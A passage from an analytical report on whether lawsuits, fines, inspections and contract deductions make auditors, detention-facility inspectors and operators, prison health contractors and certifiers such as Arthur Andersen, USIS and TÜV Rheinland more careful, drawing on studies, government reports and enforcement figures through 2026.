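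The study covers only one year on each side of the judgment. Its placebo tests, which assigned companies to groups at random, show that the result was unlikely to arise by chance, but they can't rule out another cause that began in 2017. One candidate is a ruling that year by the high court in Zhejiang, one of the four provinces, which overturned a lower court's refusal to hear an investor's claim against a different auditor. If that ruling contributed, the results would still support the view that lawsuits deter low-quality audits, but less of the effect would be due to the BDO judgment.

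The study also compared the court's judgment with a regulatory penalty. Share prices across the market rose on the day the trial began, and the researchers found no other good news to explain the rise. Prices had not moved significantly a year earlier, when the securities regulator penalised BDO over the same accounts. Investors evidently expected more from the lawsuit than from the fine, but share prices can't show whether auditors did too.

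Larger audit firms did not change their behaviour more than smaller ones, although the deep-pockets argument predicts that they would. The researchers suggest this was because all 40 firms licensed to audit listed companies were rich enough to be worth suing.

### When the law reduces auditors' liability

If lawsuits make auditors careful, audits should get worse when lawsuits become harder to win. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, studied shareholders' lawsuits against auditors in the United States from 1996 to 2016. Over those years, shareholders sued less often, judges dismissed more of the claims, and settlements shrank after a peak around 2000.

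Better audits can't be the whole reason lawsuits against auditors declined. When Honigsberg and colleagues looked only at severe restatements, which reduced a company's reported profit by at least 10%, they still found that shareholders had become less likely to sue the auditor, particularly after 2011.

Two Supreme Court decisions seem to have made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Most of these lawsuits rely on Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, which requires investors to show that the auditor meant to deceive them or was reckless. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Court told judges how to decide whether a claim contained enough evidence of this state of mind. In *Janus* (2011), it narrowed the liability of those who assist in a company's misleading statements without making them.

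Before *Tellabs* and *Janus*, federal courts in different regions followed different rules, so the two decisions changed the law more in some regions than in others. Honigsberg and colleagues compared those regions and found strong evidence that *Janus* reduced auditors' liability, but only limited evidence that *Tellabs* did. Nearly every claim that survives an early motion to dismiss ends in a settlement, so a rule that lets judges dismiss more claims saves auditors a lot of money.

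The study measured what auditors paid and did not test whether they became less careful. Someone could test this using the same regional differences. If liability deters carelessness, restatements should have risen after 2011 in the regions where *Janus* helped auditors most, including California and Virginia. Auditors still faced regulators and claims under state law, so even a well-designed test might find only a small effect.

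Evidence from another legal change seems to support the opposite conclusion. When a company sues its auditor for negligence, the auditor may argue that the company was careless too. Under the audit interference rule, the auditor can use this defence only if the company's carelessness interfered with the audit. Some American states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which shifted legal risk from auditors to their clients. According to *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Temple University's summary of research by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, these clients then paid higher audit fees and restated their accounts less often.

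The higher fees make it less likely that restatements fell just because auditors facing less risk found fewer errors. Those auditors would have had reason to charge less for the same work, so clients were probably paying for more work. Managers may also have taken more care with the accounts before the auditor arrived, as Feess and Nell's model implies they would when the auditor no longer bears the whole loss. Under either explanation, the result suggests that giving the client more to lose can improve an audit even if the auditor's own risk falls.

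### Inspections compared with fines

The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work whether or not anything has gone wrong, so inspected firms haven't necessarily just had a bad year. This makes the effect of inspections easier to study than that of lawsuits. Guo cites DeFond and Lennox (2017) and Lamoreaux and colleagues (2023) for evidence that audits improve after inspections. The study of BDO China cites Lamoreaux (2016), on foreign companies listed in the United States, for a similar conclusion about clients' accounts.

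Inspections also make lawsuits easier to bring. The University of Kansas article *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* describes research by Brant Christensen, Nathan Lundstrom and Nathan Newton. After a company went bankrupt or suffered a similar loss, investors were more likely to sue its auditor if it was a smaller firm that the PCAOB had publicly criticized. They found no clear effect for the four largest firms, probably because lawyers already know a lot about them.

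Some of the benefit of inspections may therefore come from the threat of a lawsuit, even though Pritchard hoped that expert inspectors could replace the courts. An auditor who knows that investors' lawyers will read the inspection report wants a good one to avoid being sued as well as to satisfy the inspectors. But the auditor also has a reason to be guarded with the inspectors, just as clients withheld evidence from the accountants' professional body.

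It is less clear that a bad inspection report makes an auditor lose clients. Guo cites Lennox and Pittman (2010), who found that American audit firms did not lose market share after one. More recently, the PCAOB interviewed over 250 chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditor. The chairs described inspection reports as an important consideration, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. But they were speaking to the body that writes the reports, and their actual choices of auditor would be better evidence.

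KPMG's use of stolen inspection data is a strong sign that audit firms care about their inspection results. It also shows that a firm that knows which audits inspectors will examine can improve its results without improving its audits in general. Gujarat's back-checks avoided this problem by keeping the time and place secret.

François Larmande and Cédric Lesage concluded that a greater threat of regulatory fines makes audits more effective but less efficient, according to a summary of their work in Starling Insights' *Regulatory Oversight and Audit Quality* (2023). They suggest that staff become reluctant to try new tools or methods because an unfamiliar approach is harder to defend if something goes wrong. Inspections with milder consequences might avoid this problem.

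The evidence does not allow a direct comparison of inspections with fines and lawsuits, because audit firms in the United States face all three at once, and a firm that has just paid a large fine can expect closer inspection afterwards. Unlike larger fines, however, inspections raise the chance of detecting careless work.

### How often auditors pay, and how much

Auditors rarely pay for a failed audit. Rajgopal and colleagues found 153 companies over 21 years where an investor class action against the auditor survived dismissal. That is about seven a year in a country with thousands of listed companies. Lennox and Li report that investors who sue over false accounts seldom name the auditor as a defendant. The largest audit firms are 7.1% less likely than others to be named, but they contribute significantly more to the payout when they are.

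Lawsuits have cost audit firms far more than regulators have. Honigsberg and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that lawsuits cost the firms about 15% of their revenue. That estimate may be too high, because it came from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, when audit firms were asking the government to limit their liability. Lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American audit firm, in 1990.

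The PCAOB, by contrast, had imposed only $112 million in penalties in its history by the end of 2025, barely more than the SEC's single fine on EY. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* gives recent figures for cases about audit performance, which make up most of the total.

| Year | Cases about audits | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | 18 | $1.1 million |
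| 2022 | 29 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 37 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 40 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 33 | $17.6 million |

Four respondents paid nearly two-thirds of the total fines in 2025, and the median fine on a firm was $175,000. That is about 3% of the $5.8 million that the average company in Pritchard's sample of large clients paid for one year's audit two decades ago. Many of the fined firms are small and have much smaller clients, so the fine would have hurt them more than this comparison suggests.

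In the earlier invented example, skipping tests adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a penalty five years later. On those assumptions, the added risk of a $175,000 fine would be equivalent to an immediate cost of about $2,200, which would not pay for many hours of an auditor's time. Even for EY's $100 million penalty, the equivalent would be only about $1.2 million, spread across all the audits that the firm could do more cheaply by cutting corners.

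Auditors probably fear the PCAOB's other sanctions more than its fines. About a fifth of the firms in its 2025 cases lost their registration, temporarily or permanently. The PCAOB also permanently barred individuals from auditing public companies in a quarter of the cases involving individuals. For a small firm that depends on a few listed clients, either sanction would cost much more than the fine.

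### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the SEC and the PCAOB together brought 39 cases against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, and the money they collected fell from $52.2 million to $17.9 million (Forman and Karageorge, 2026, *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*). The SEC brought only two of the 39 cases.

PCAOB enforcement fell after a change in leadership. The SEC's new chairman asked the PCAOB's head, Erica Williams, to resign in July 2025, and the PCAOB had imposed 98% of its penalties for the year before she left. Congress had considered abolishing the PCAOB that spring. The PCAOB's 2026 budget cut enforcement spending by 15%. Forman and Karageorge expected the number of cases to fall back towards its 2018–2021 level, and penalties could drop by as much as 85%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025*.

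The SEC's overall enforcement declined further in the year to September 2026. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the agency brought 348 enforcement actions in total, down from 456 the year before, and that the payments it ordered fell from $2.7 billion to $1.1 billion. The cases involving auditors included one against a partner in charge of an audit and one against a firm that had not followed auditing standards. The SEC (2026) said that numbers were not the most telling measure and that it was focusing on serious misconduct, including failures by gatekeepers.

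The PCAOB's direction is less certain. In August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) reports that on September 30 it won a court case arising from its disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including one for the large global networks and one for "super intelligence", according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

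This retreat could eventually show whether fines kept auditors careful. If they did, audits from 2025 onwards should be worse than earlier ones. Researchers will have to wait for the errors to come out, and restatements may be a poor guide if regulators are also examining fewer companies' accounts, because audits could then look better while getting worse. The SEC's accounting and auditing cases, which include those against companies and executives, fell by 68% in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*.

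### Why the results conflict

The sharpest conflict is between the studies in which auditors improved after a lawsuit and the study of the audit interference rule, in which accounts improved when auditors faced less risk from lawsuits. Both results can be right, because accurate accounts depend on the client as well as the auditor. In the states that rejected the rule, clients had more incentive to prevent errors and auditors had less, and clients may have been in a better position to prevent them. The change also affected only claims by clients, so investors could still sue as before.

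The evidence on exam cheating is also divided. Guo found better audits at penalised firms and their domestic competitors, but the Dutch firms kept cheating after hearing about a case elsewhere. Auditors may have improved the work they expected someone to check. Inspectors regularly examine how auditors test a client's internal controls, but few people outside a firm would notice staff sharing answers to a training test. The Dutch firms also had a different national regulator, and Guo found no improvement across borders.

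Fines had little apparent effect in China but seem to have worked on the firms in Guo's study. The size of the fines may explain the difference. The average Chinese penalty was about $200,000, while the American fines for cheating reached $100 million and came with publicity that drove some clients away.

Auditors also seem to have responded to penalties with less indiscriminate caution than credit rating agencies did. Taiwanese audit partners did not give more false warnings after a lawsuit than before, and the extra adverse opinions in Guo's study went to companies with real problems. One likely reason is that an auditor who criticises a sound company may lose it to a competitor, whereas companies have few other rating agencies to turn to because three control almost the entire market.

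## Evidence from detention, prison health care and medicine

Few careless audits are discovered, so auditors seldom face penalties for them. In US immigration detention, however, inspectors record thousands of faults, and the government can deduct money from a contractor's bill without going to court. Government records therefore show how often officials impose a penalty when they already know about a problem.

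Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people it is trying to deport. At the end of fiscal year 2017, it held more than 35,000 of them in 211 facilities, only five of which it owned. Private companies and local governments ran most of the rest. ICE paid a small company, the Nakamoto Group, to inspect the facilities. Nakamoto was the contracted evaluator, but ICE's dealings with the operators also show whether officials use the penalties a contract allows.

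### Inspections that were hard to fail

The facilities did not choose or pay Nakamoto, so it had little reason to please any one of them. But it had reason to please ICE, which was responsible for conditions in the facilities and needed the detention space. A failed inspection could be a problem for ICE as well as for the operator.

For the report *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018), staff from the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), attended two inspections by Nakamoto and two by ICE's own Office of Detention Oversight. Both inspection teams looked for "deficiencies", ICE's word for breaches of its detention standards.

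| | Nakamoto | ICE's own inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities inspected each year | About 100 | About 30 |
| Standards checked | 39 to 42 | 15 or 16 |
| Usual team, for three days | Three to five people | Six or seven people |
| Standards per inspector | About ten | Two or three |
| Interviews with detainees | 85 to 100 reported, mostly brief group conversations | About 30, one-on-one and in private |
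| Deficiencies at the same 29 facilities, fiscal 2016 | 209 | 475 |

The last row is a rough back-check. ICE's inspectors found more than twice as many deficiencies as Nakamoto's while checking fewer than half as many standards. The two teams may have visited at different times, so conditions may have changed between inspections. ICE's count also includes 106 deficiencies that facilities fixed during the visit, and Nakamoto did not track such fixes. Without those, ICE's inspectors still found 369.

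Some Nakamoto inspectors accepted what staff told them without checking. They did not look at records to confirm that drivers had the right licences, for example, and they asked an admissions officer about the law library. Nakamoto's contract required private interviews, but its inspectors talked to groups of detainees in front of facility staff and picked people who spoke English. At one facility, nobody could dial a toll-free number, including the inspector general's hotline, until the third day of the inspection, but a Nakamoto inspector had recorded that the hotline was working on the second day.

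Lack of time explains part of this. ICE had asked for checks on more than 650 items in three days. The inspector who assessed medical care had 20 checklists, each requiring a review of 10 to 20 patient records, or 200 to 400 reviews in all. A fine alone would not have made the job feasible at that staffing level, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat whose fees did not cover the cost of sampling. But lack of time does not explain why an inspector recorded a hotline as working when calls could not go through.

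ICE also did little to check Nakamoto's work. DHS OIG found no evidence that the responsible division had made a quality assurance visit in four years. ICE employees still knew about the problem. Some told DHS OIG that Nakamoto's inspections were "very, very, very difficult to fail", and one official suggested they were "useless".

### The inspector kept its contract

ICE could have penalised Nakamoto by hiring another inspector, which would not have required proving anything. But Nakamoto was still ICE's only contracted inspector the year after the critical report, according to KFF Health News' *Inspector Paints A Rosy Picture Of Migrant Detention Centers*. ICE had awarded it more than $55 million in contracts since 2007.

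*Warren, Colleagues Demand Answers From ICE Following Investigation of For-Profit Contractors* (2019), a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes a letter in which Nakamoto disputed the findings. DHS OIG replied that the letter contained factual errors and misrepresented its report. Truthout's *Private Contractor Defends Detention Inspections Deemed Useless by ICE Staff* reported that ICE approved a $3.7 million extension in September, six days before members of Congress questioned the company about its inspections.

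Nakamoto won the work again in August 2020, against two other bidders, in a contract worth up to $17.2 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. ICE had committed only $10.9 million of that by the time the contract ended in February 2025. ICE may have wanted fewer inspections, but nothing in the contract data links the shortfall to their quality. In March 2025, Nakamoto received a six-month order worth about $1.4 million for training, advice and compliance assessments. It was the only bidder, according to OrangeSlices AI's *The Nakamoto Group awarded DHS ICE National Detention Standards Compliance Support contract*.

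ICE did respond to the criticism in another way, by having senior officials accompany Nakamoto's inspectors, according to a spokeswoman cited in an article summarised in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US govt contractor Nakamoto Group allegedly overlooked abuse at detention centers*. This supervision might improve the work more than a fine would, because an official on site can see whether an interview is private. Finding out whether it did would require repeating the comparison at the 29 facilities.

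The shortage of bidders may partly explain why ICE kept the same inspection contractor. A buyer with only one or two alternatives risks having no inspector if it drops the one it has. Lenient inspections may also have suited ICE. ICE would be expected to renew the contract in either case, so the renewal isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Thousands of deficiencies and two deductions

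ICE had more direct ways to penalise the operators of its facilities. When an operator broke its contract, an official could issue a Contract Discrepancy Report describing the problem and setting a deadline for correcting it. ICE could then withhold part of a payment until the operator fixed the problem, or deduct the money permanently.

*ICE Does Not Fully Use Contracting Tools* (2019), a DHS OIG report, found that inspectors and monitors recorded 14,003 deficiencies at 106 detention facilities between October 2015 and June 2018. Over that period, ICE made two deductions from its payments for the facilities and never withheld payment. One deduction followed three years of repeated deficiencies, mainly in health care and mental health care. The other followed a Labor Department order over underpaid wages, not an inspection.

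The two deductions came to about $3.9 million, or 0.13% of the more than $3 billion that ICE paid the operators over the same period. That is roughly $280 per deficiency, even counting the money for the unpaid wages.

Many deficiencies were too minor to deserve a fine. One facility, for instance, had left the times of its daily head counts out of its handbook. But others were serious, such as failing to tell ICE about alleged sexual assaults. ICE's guidance said a deduction might be appropriate when a contractor repeatedly failed to correct a problem, and in 2016 its inspectors found 21 repeat deficiencies in 29 inspections.

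Some operators evidently did not expect a penalty. One facility broke a standard that lets detainees help each other prepare legal documents, and told ICE that it "chooses not to change its policy".

More inspections can't make up for officials who almost never act on the findings. In the earlier invented example, a firm faced a 20% added chance of a prompt penalty, and the fine had to reach $1.25 million before careful work paid off. That assumed officials would penalize the firm whenever it was caught. If they act on only one in ten of the cases they find, the added chance falls to 2% and the fine has to rise to $12.5 million.

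### Why officials did not act

The instructions for penalising an operator were in the quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the government will measure a contractor's work. Only 28 of the 106 contracts included one. DHS OIG asked 11 of the officials who monitored contracts whether they could issue a discrepancy report without a plan. Five said yes, two said no, two thought they could issue the report but not seek a penalty, and two did not know.

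These officials also answered to managers who had other priorities. They reported to supervisors at headquarters until 2010, when ICE put them under its local field offices, which manage detention in their areas. Two of the officials told DHS OIG that they hesitated to report violations because they feared retaliation from field office managers. Three field offices restricted officials' travel to the facilities they were supposed to monitor. Other officials had too much to do, including one who oversaw 22 contracts.

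The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later heard similar complaints. Contract monitors in eight of twelve field offices raised concerns, including that supervisors limited their use of enforcement tools. GAO concluded that the monitors were not independent enough.

A field office has a reason to avoid disputes with an operator because it needs somewhere to hold detainees the next day. Auditors paid by their clients face a similar problem, since a partner who finds a fault may lose the client. Having a government agency choose and pay the contractor does not remove the problem if the agency depends on that contractor.

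### Waivers

An operator that could not or would not meet a standard could instead ask ICE to waive it. ICE approved 96% of the 68 requests that field offices submitted between September 2016 and July 2018. In DHS OIG's sample of 65 approved waivers, 62 had no end date.

Some waivers may have been sensible, because an old jail can't always change its layout and a standard can conflict with state law. Others removed protections the standards were written to provide. ICE let one facility use a type of tear gas ten times more toxic than the permitted pepper spray, according to the waiver request. It let another house people with serious criminal histories alongside people with minor records or none.

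Waivers also make later inspections less informative. Once ICE has waived a standard, the same practice no longer counts as a violation, so the facility's record improves even though nothing has changed for detainees. Most contracting officers did not know that ICE was granting waivers after signing contracts, and the officials who approved the waivers had no documented authority to do so.

### Camp East Montana

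ICE agreed in 2019 to develop a process for adding surveillance plans to its contracts. Seven years later, the lack of a plan prevented it from fining the operator of its largest facility, according to GAO's *Immigration Detention* (June 2026).

Camp East Montana is a group of large tents on an army base in El Paso, Texas. In July 2025, the Army awarded the camp's contract, worth up to $1.3 billion, to Acquisition Logistics, which had never run a detention facility. Senior leaders wanted the camp open quickly, so the Army left out the surveillance plan, and ICE skipped the inspection that its policy requires before a facility takes its first detainees.

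Between December 2025 and March 2026, ICE issued eight discrepancy reports. They covered a guard's loss of a loaded gun, an escape, a suicide, and a death that the coroner ruled a homicide. ICE officials told GAO that they could not impose a financial penalty for any of these incidents without a surveillance plan and meaningful performance measures.

WTOP News' *Inspection finds dozens of violations of detention standards* (2026) reports that a three-day inspection in February 2026 found 49 deficiencies, while no other inspection by the same office that year had found more than 13. The company had refused to give ICE information about its staffing.

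Acquisition Logistics lost business when ICE ended its contract in April 2026, but ICE ended it "for convenience", which means the government did not have to prove the company had failed. Other contractors can't tell from such a decision how much the violations influenced it. When GAO reported in June, it was too early to say whether the replacement contractor was doing better or whether its contract would include a surveillance plan.

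The original contract also limited how much ICE could reduce its payments. It fixed the price of meals according to the camp's capacity, so between October 2025 and March 2026 ICE paid about $7.1 million for meals it did not need. A government that wants to pay less for poor or unnecessary work has to include terms for this in the contract before it signs.

### A deduction with little visible effect

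ICE did use a financial penalty at the Cibola County Correctional Center in New Mexico, which the private prison company CoreCivic runs. Bureaucracy Times' *ICE Fined Contractor Over Security Failures* (2026), a secondary account of an inspector general's report, gives the sequence:

- **September 2024:** ICE found that staff were not keeping track of detainees' razors and had left some security posts empty. Checks in October and December found more loose razors.
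- **April 2025:** ICE began weekly inspections and deducted $28,727.66 from CoreCivic's bill.
- **June 2025:** ICE found 54 razors in two housing units, along with a cellphone, broken glass and two gallons of home-made alcohol.
- **September 2025:** Inspectors from DHS OIG arrived unannounced and found a bunk ladder with jagged metal edges and prohibited string.

The deduction was small. A second GAO report, *Immigration Detention* (November 2026), found that privately operated facilities charged ICE a median of $151 per person per day. At that rate, the deduction equaled the cost of holding 190 people for one day. It probably would not have paid one guard for a year, so leaving a post empty could still have been cheaper than filling it.

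Cibola is weak evidence that fines don't work, because weekly inspections would have found more contraband even if the amount had not increased. The September findings were also less alarming than the razors found in June. Security might have improved, or the inspectors might have looked in different places. Still, a small deduction and weekly checks failed to bring the facility into compliance within five months.

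The one facility that ICE penalised for repeated deficiencies before 2018 provides no better evidence. DHS OIG did not report whether health care there improved afterwards, and ICE did not track whether its discrepancy reports had any effect. Comparing contracts with and without surveillance plans would not settle the question either, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. Eighteen of the 19 facilities that private companies ran directly for ICE or that held only ICE detainees had a plan, but only 10 of the 87 others did.

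### Corrections without fines

ICE got many deficiencies corrected without taking any money from operators. In fiscal 2017, its on-site monitors noted 6,216 deficiencies and resolved 4,331, or about 70%. They covered 54 facilities, talked to detainees and checked kitchens and housing units, often daily or weekly. They could not order operators to make changes and relied on local field offices for support. Monitors told DHS OIG that they got more done where the field office backed them up.

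When ICE's own inspectors found deficiencies in 2016, facilities likewise fixed 22% of them before the inspectors left. The facilities repaired telephones, for example, and stopped charging detainees for medical visits.

These were probably the easier problems to fix, and some may have come back. Operators may also have cooperated because they feared losing the contract. Still, the monitors' record suggests that an operator will often correct a fault as soon as someone points it out, if the fix is cheap. Financial penalties matter more for faults that are expensive to fix, such as having too few guards or nurses, because a reminder won't be enough.

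### Fewer recorded deficiencies

ICE recorded nearly 70% fewer deficiencies in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022, according to *Inside ICE's Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities* by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The share of facilities rated "Superior" nearly tripled between fiscal 2024 and the following July. These changes would indicate a remarkable improvement if recorded deficiencies were a reliable measure of quality.

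POGO points out that ICE had also weakened its standards and carried out fewer inspections. In the period POGO studied, ICE never failed a facility dedicated to its own detainees. Bureaucracy Times' *ICE Loosened Inspections and Dropped a Funding Safeguard* (2026) reports that ICE halved its inspections while the average number of people in detention rose by 52%, to more than 61,000. Congress also dropped a funding safeguard for failing facilities from its 2026 spending law.

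A failing grade can close a facility, so operators have a strong reason to pass, but an agency short of space also has a reason not to fail them. Pritchard made a similar point about expulsion from the accountants' professional body. ICE might have been more willing to impose a moderate deduction, since it could still keep the beds.

Officials also need enough staff to impose penalties. In November 2026, GAO reported that ICE was still trying to fill 55 of the 87 positions for overseeing facilities and checking their bills. In *Immigration Detention* (May 2025), GAO had urged the department to define goals and measures for its inspection programmes. Without these, the department can't tell whether a fall in deficiencies means safer facilities or less thorough inspections.

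### Medical care in custody

A detention centre can pass an inspection of its medical care even when actual conditions are poor. POGO's *Outsourced Oversight* reports that Nakamoto found the Adelanto detention centre in California met every standard in 2017 and 2018, including those for medical care and suicide prevention. In May 2018, DHS OIG inspectors saw bedsheets hanging throughout the facility, which some staff called "nooses".

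At Camp East Montana, the contractor was supposed to give every new arrival a skin test for tuberculosis. It used a symptom questionnaire instead, and in November 2025 a detainee with tuberculosis was living among the general population. An ICE medical team found that the contractor had not followed up its initial screenings with full health assessments. None of the detainees with diabetes or HIV had a treatment plan. The questionnaire replaced a test with a cheaper record, and an inspector who only checked that each file contained a screening form could have missed the difference.

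States and counties also hire companies, such as Corizon and Wellpath, to treat people in prisons and jails. A contract can require a certain number of nurses and deduct money for unfilled shifts. These deductions are easy to calculate, but they work only if they exceed what the company saves. If a shift costs $500 in wages and the deduction is $400, the company gains $100 by leaving it empty. Even a large enough deduction encourages only attendance, because it doesn't depend on whether the nurse examined anyone properly.

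A judge who has ordered a prison system to improve its health care can fine the government for disobeying, and the government may try to recover the money from its contractor. Prisoners can also sue the contractor, but to win a constitutional claim they have to show "deliberate indifference" to a serious medical need, which is harder to prove than negligence.

Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits and can keep successful claimants from collecting some or all of what they are owed. In 2022 Corizon split itself in two and left many of the claims against it with one of the resulting companies, Tehum Care Services, which filed for bankruptcy the next year. Wellpath filed in 2024. Shavell's judgment-proof firms have too few assets to pay what they owe, but a company can also separate its business from its liabilities, as Corizon did.

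To test whether these penalties work, a study could follow care in the same jails before and after a penalty, and compare it with care in other jails that use the same company but had no penalty. Comparing death rates in jails with private and public health care would not show the penalties' effect. A county may hire a company because its jail already has serious problems, and people in one jail may be sicker than those in another.

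### Malpractice lawsuits

Medicine offers a better test of general deterrence because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Many have capped damages for pain and suffering. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors and hospitals more careful, patients should suffer more avoidable injuries after a state adopts a cap than in states without one. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

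Insurance is one reason to expect caps on damages to have only a small effect on individual doctors. A doctor's insurer usually pays the damages, and premiums often depend more on speciality and location than on how carefully the doctor works, so a cap may make little difference to what he gains by being careful. A cap also reduces the size of a payment without changing the chance of being sued, so a doctor who mainly fears the lawsuit itself has as much reason to be careful as before.

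A hospital may respond differently. Many large hospitals pay some or all claims themselves, so a cap saves them money directly. They also set nurse staffing and decide how much to spend on preventing infections and falls. A study of infections and falls could therefore find that a cap made care less safe, even if studies of deaths or doctors' treatment decisions found no change.

The effect of a cap on damages also depends on what kind of extra care lawsuits prompt. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need, much as an auditor may add paperwork to protect himself. A cap could save money without harming patients if lawsuits lead to more scans but not fewer injuries, but it could make care more dangerous if lawsuits lead hospitals to hire enough nurses.

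## What happened to certifiers and contractors after public failures

A public disaster exposes careless work that might otherwise have stayed hidden. It also reveals which firm signed the report, so clients can leave at once and victims know whom to sue. If lawsuits and lost business make evaluators more careful at all, the effect should be clearest in these cases.

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, which collapsed in 2001. USIS ran background checks on people who needed US security clearances. TÜV Rheinland certified a French maker of breast implants, and TÜV SÜD, a separate German company, declared a Brazilian dam stable a few months before it gave way.

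These cases are famous because the harm was enormous, so they are a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary mistake. They also can't show how evaluators behave when they expect an error to stay hidden. In most of them, something else happened at the same time, such as a new law or a cyberattack, so it is hard to tell what effect the penalty had.

| | Arthur Andersen | USIS | TÜV Rheinland | TÜV SÜD |
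|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it did wrong | Approved misleading accounts; staff shredded documents | Skipped quality reviews, according to the US government | Checked an implant maker negligently, according to French courts | Issued fraudulent stability declarations, according to Brazil's comptroller; it denies this |
| Time to a serious penalty | Months | Three years from a whistleblower's lawsuit to the loss of its contracts | Three years to a first judgment, then years of appeals | Almost five years to a tiny fine; civil ruling expected in 2027 |
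| Size of the penalty | The whole firm | Its main contracts, and at least $30 million | One order equal to about 2% of its 2025 revenue | A fine of 0.1% of its Brazilian unit's revenue; claims equal to a sixth of the group's |
| Did clients leave? | Yes | Yes, its main client | Not visibly | A court stopped its dam work in Brazil; the group grew |
| Did practice change? | Yes, but new laws may be the reason | The government took over final reviews | The EU required surprise visits | The state tightened its rules, with uncertain results |

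### Arthur Andersen

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million for auditing and consulting in 2000, little more than half a percent of Andersen's annual worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. Judge Easterbrook had reasoned in *DiLeo* that no sensible audit firm would risk its whole business for such a client, but Andersen did. Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that audited it, which fits Ehrmann and Prinz's argument that a local partner's incentives can differ from the firm's.

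In June 2001, before Enron collapsed, the SEC fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. The fine was less than 0.1% of Andersen's revenue, and it came after Enron had published most of its misleading accounts, so it does not show whether an earlier fine would have deterred the firm.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Losing its clients hurt the firm far more than the court's $500,000 fine.

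The departure of Arthur Andersen's clients doesn't prove that clients punish bad auditors, because many had a simpler reason to leave. American rules barred a firm with a criminal conviction from auditing public companies, so a client that stayed risked having nobody to sign its accounts. Many clients also followed their old audit teams to rival firms, where many of the same people went on auditing the same companies after the Andersen name disappeared.

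Nobody can say with confidence whether the surviving firms became more careful because of what happened to Andersen. In July 2002, Congress passed a law that created the PCAOB and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Either change could have improved audits by itself. The charge against Andersen also concerned destroying documents, so another firm could have concluded that it needed a better document retention policy rather than better audits.

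Arthur Andersen's collapse may have made prosecutors more lenient. In 2005, KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. It paid $456 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if it complied with a settlement. Many observers attributed the agreement to fear of losing another large audit firm. Prosecutors often settle with companies for other reasons, so this case alone doesn't show that the collapse changed their approach.

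Later penalties fit the same explanation. Regulators permanently shut down BF Borgers, a small firm, but let EY keep auditing after its record $100 million fine. The comparison is imperfect because BF Borgers had faked audits, while EY's staff had cheated on exams. Still, closing EY would have left thousands of companies looking for an auditor among its few large competitors.

### USIS and the background checks

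The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the US government's workforce, hired USIS to investigate people who needed security clearances. In 2011 a former USIS manager sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue contractors for defrauding the government and keep a share of what they recover. The Justice Department later joined the case and alleged in 2014 that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had sent OPM at least 665,000 files, about 40% of its cases, without fully reviewing them.

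A file without a final review could still be correct, and the lawsuit never established how many were wrong. But OPM was paying for those reviews and apparently could not tell from the finished files that USIS had skipped them. The government also alleged that USIS skipped them to increase its revenue, since it could bill for a case once it had sent the file.

OPM kept using USIS for months after the government set out its allegations. In August 2014, USIS disclosed that hackers had broken into its computers. OPM suspended the company's work and let its contracts lapse the following month. The timing suggests that the cyberattack influenced the decision more than the skipped reviews did, although the lawsuit probably counted against USIS too.

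Losing OPM's work badly damaged USIS. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. That August, the parent settled the lawsuit by giving up at least $30 million that the government owed it, or about $45 for each file in the allegation. The settlement did not determine whether USIS was liable.

The decision also hurt the government, because USIS had been OPM's largest investigation contractor and the remaining companies could not replace it quickly. The backlog of investigations grew to more than 700,000 by 2018. Stricter investigation rules and a separate theft of data from OPM's own computers added to the delays, so the loss of USIS explains only part of the backlog.

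OPM made its most useful change in early 2014, when it decided that only federal employees would carry out the final quality check. Until then, USIS had been reviewing its own investigators' files. After the change, contractors could no longer skip the check, whether or not they feared a lawsuit.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs approval from a "notified body", a certifier authorised by a national government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. It knew in advance when TÜV Rheinland would visit and hid the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

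TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Patients argued that it should have checked PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that the company bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. As with the Jensen Farms audit, the dispute was about scope. TÜV Rheinland had to assess the quality system and the design of the implants, but it did not have to test the silicone in finished implants.

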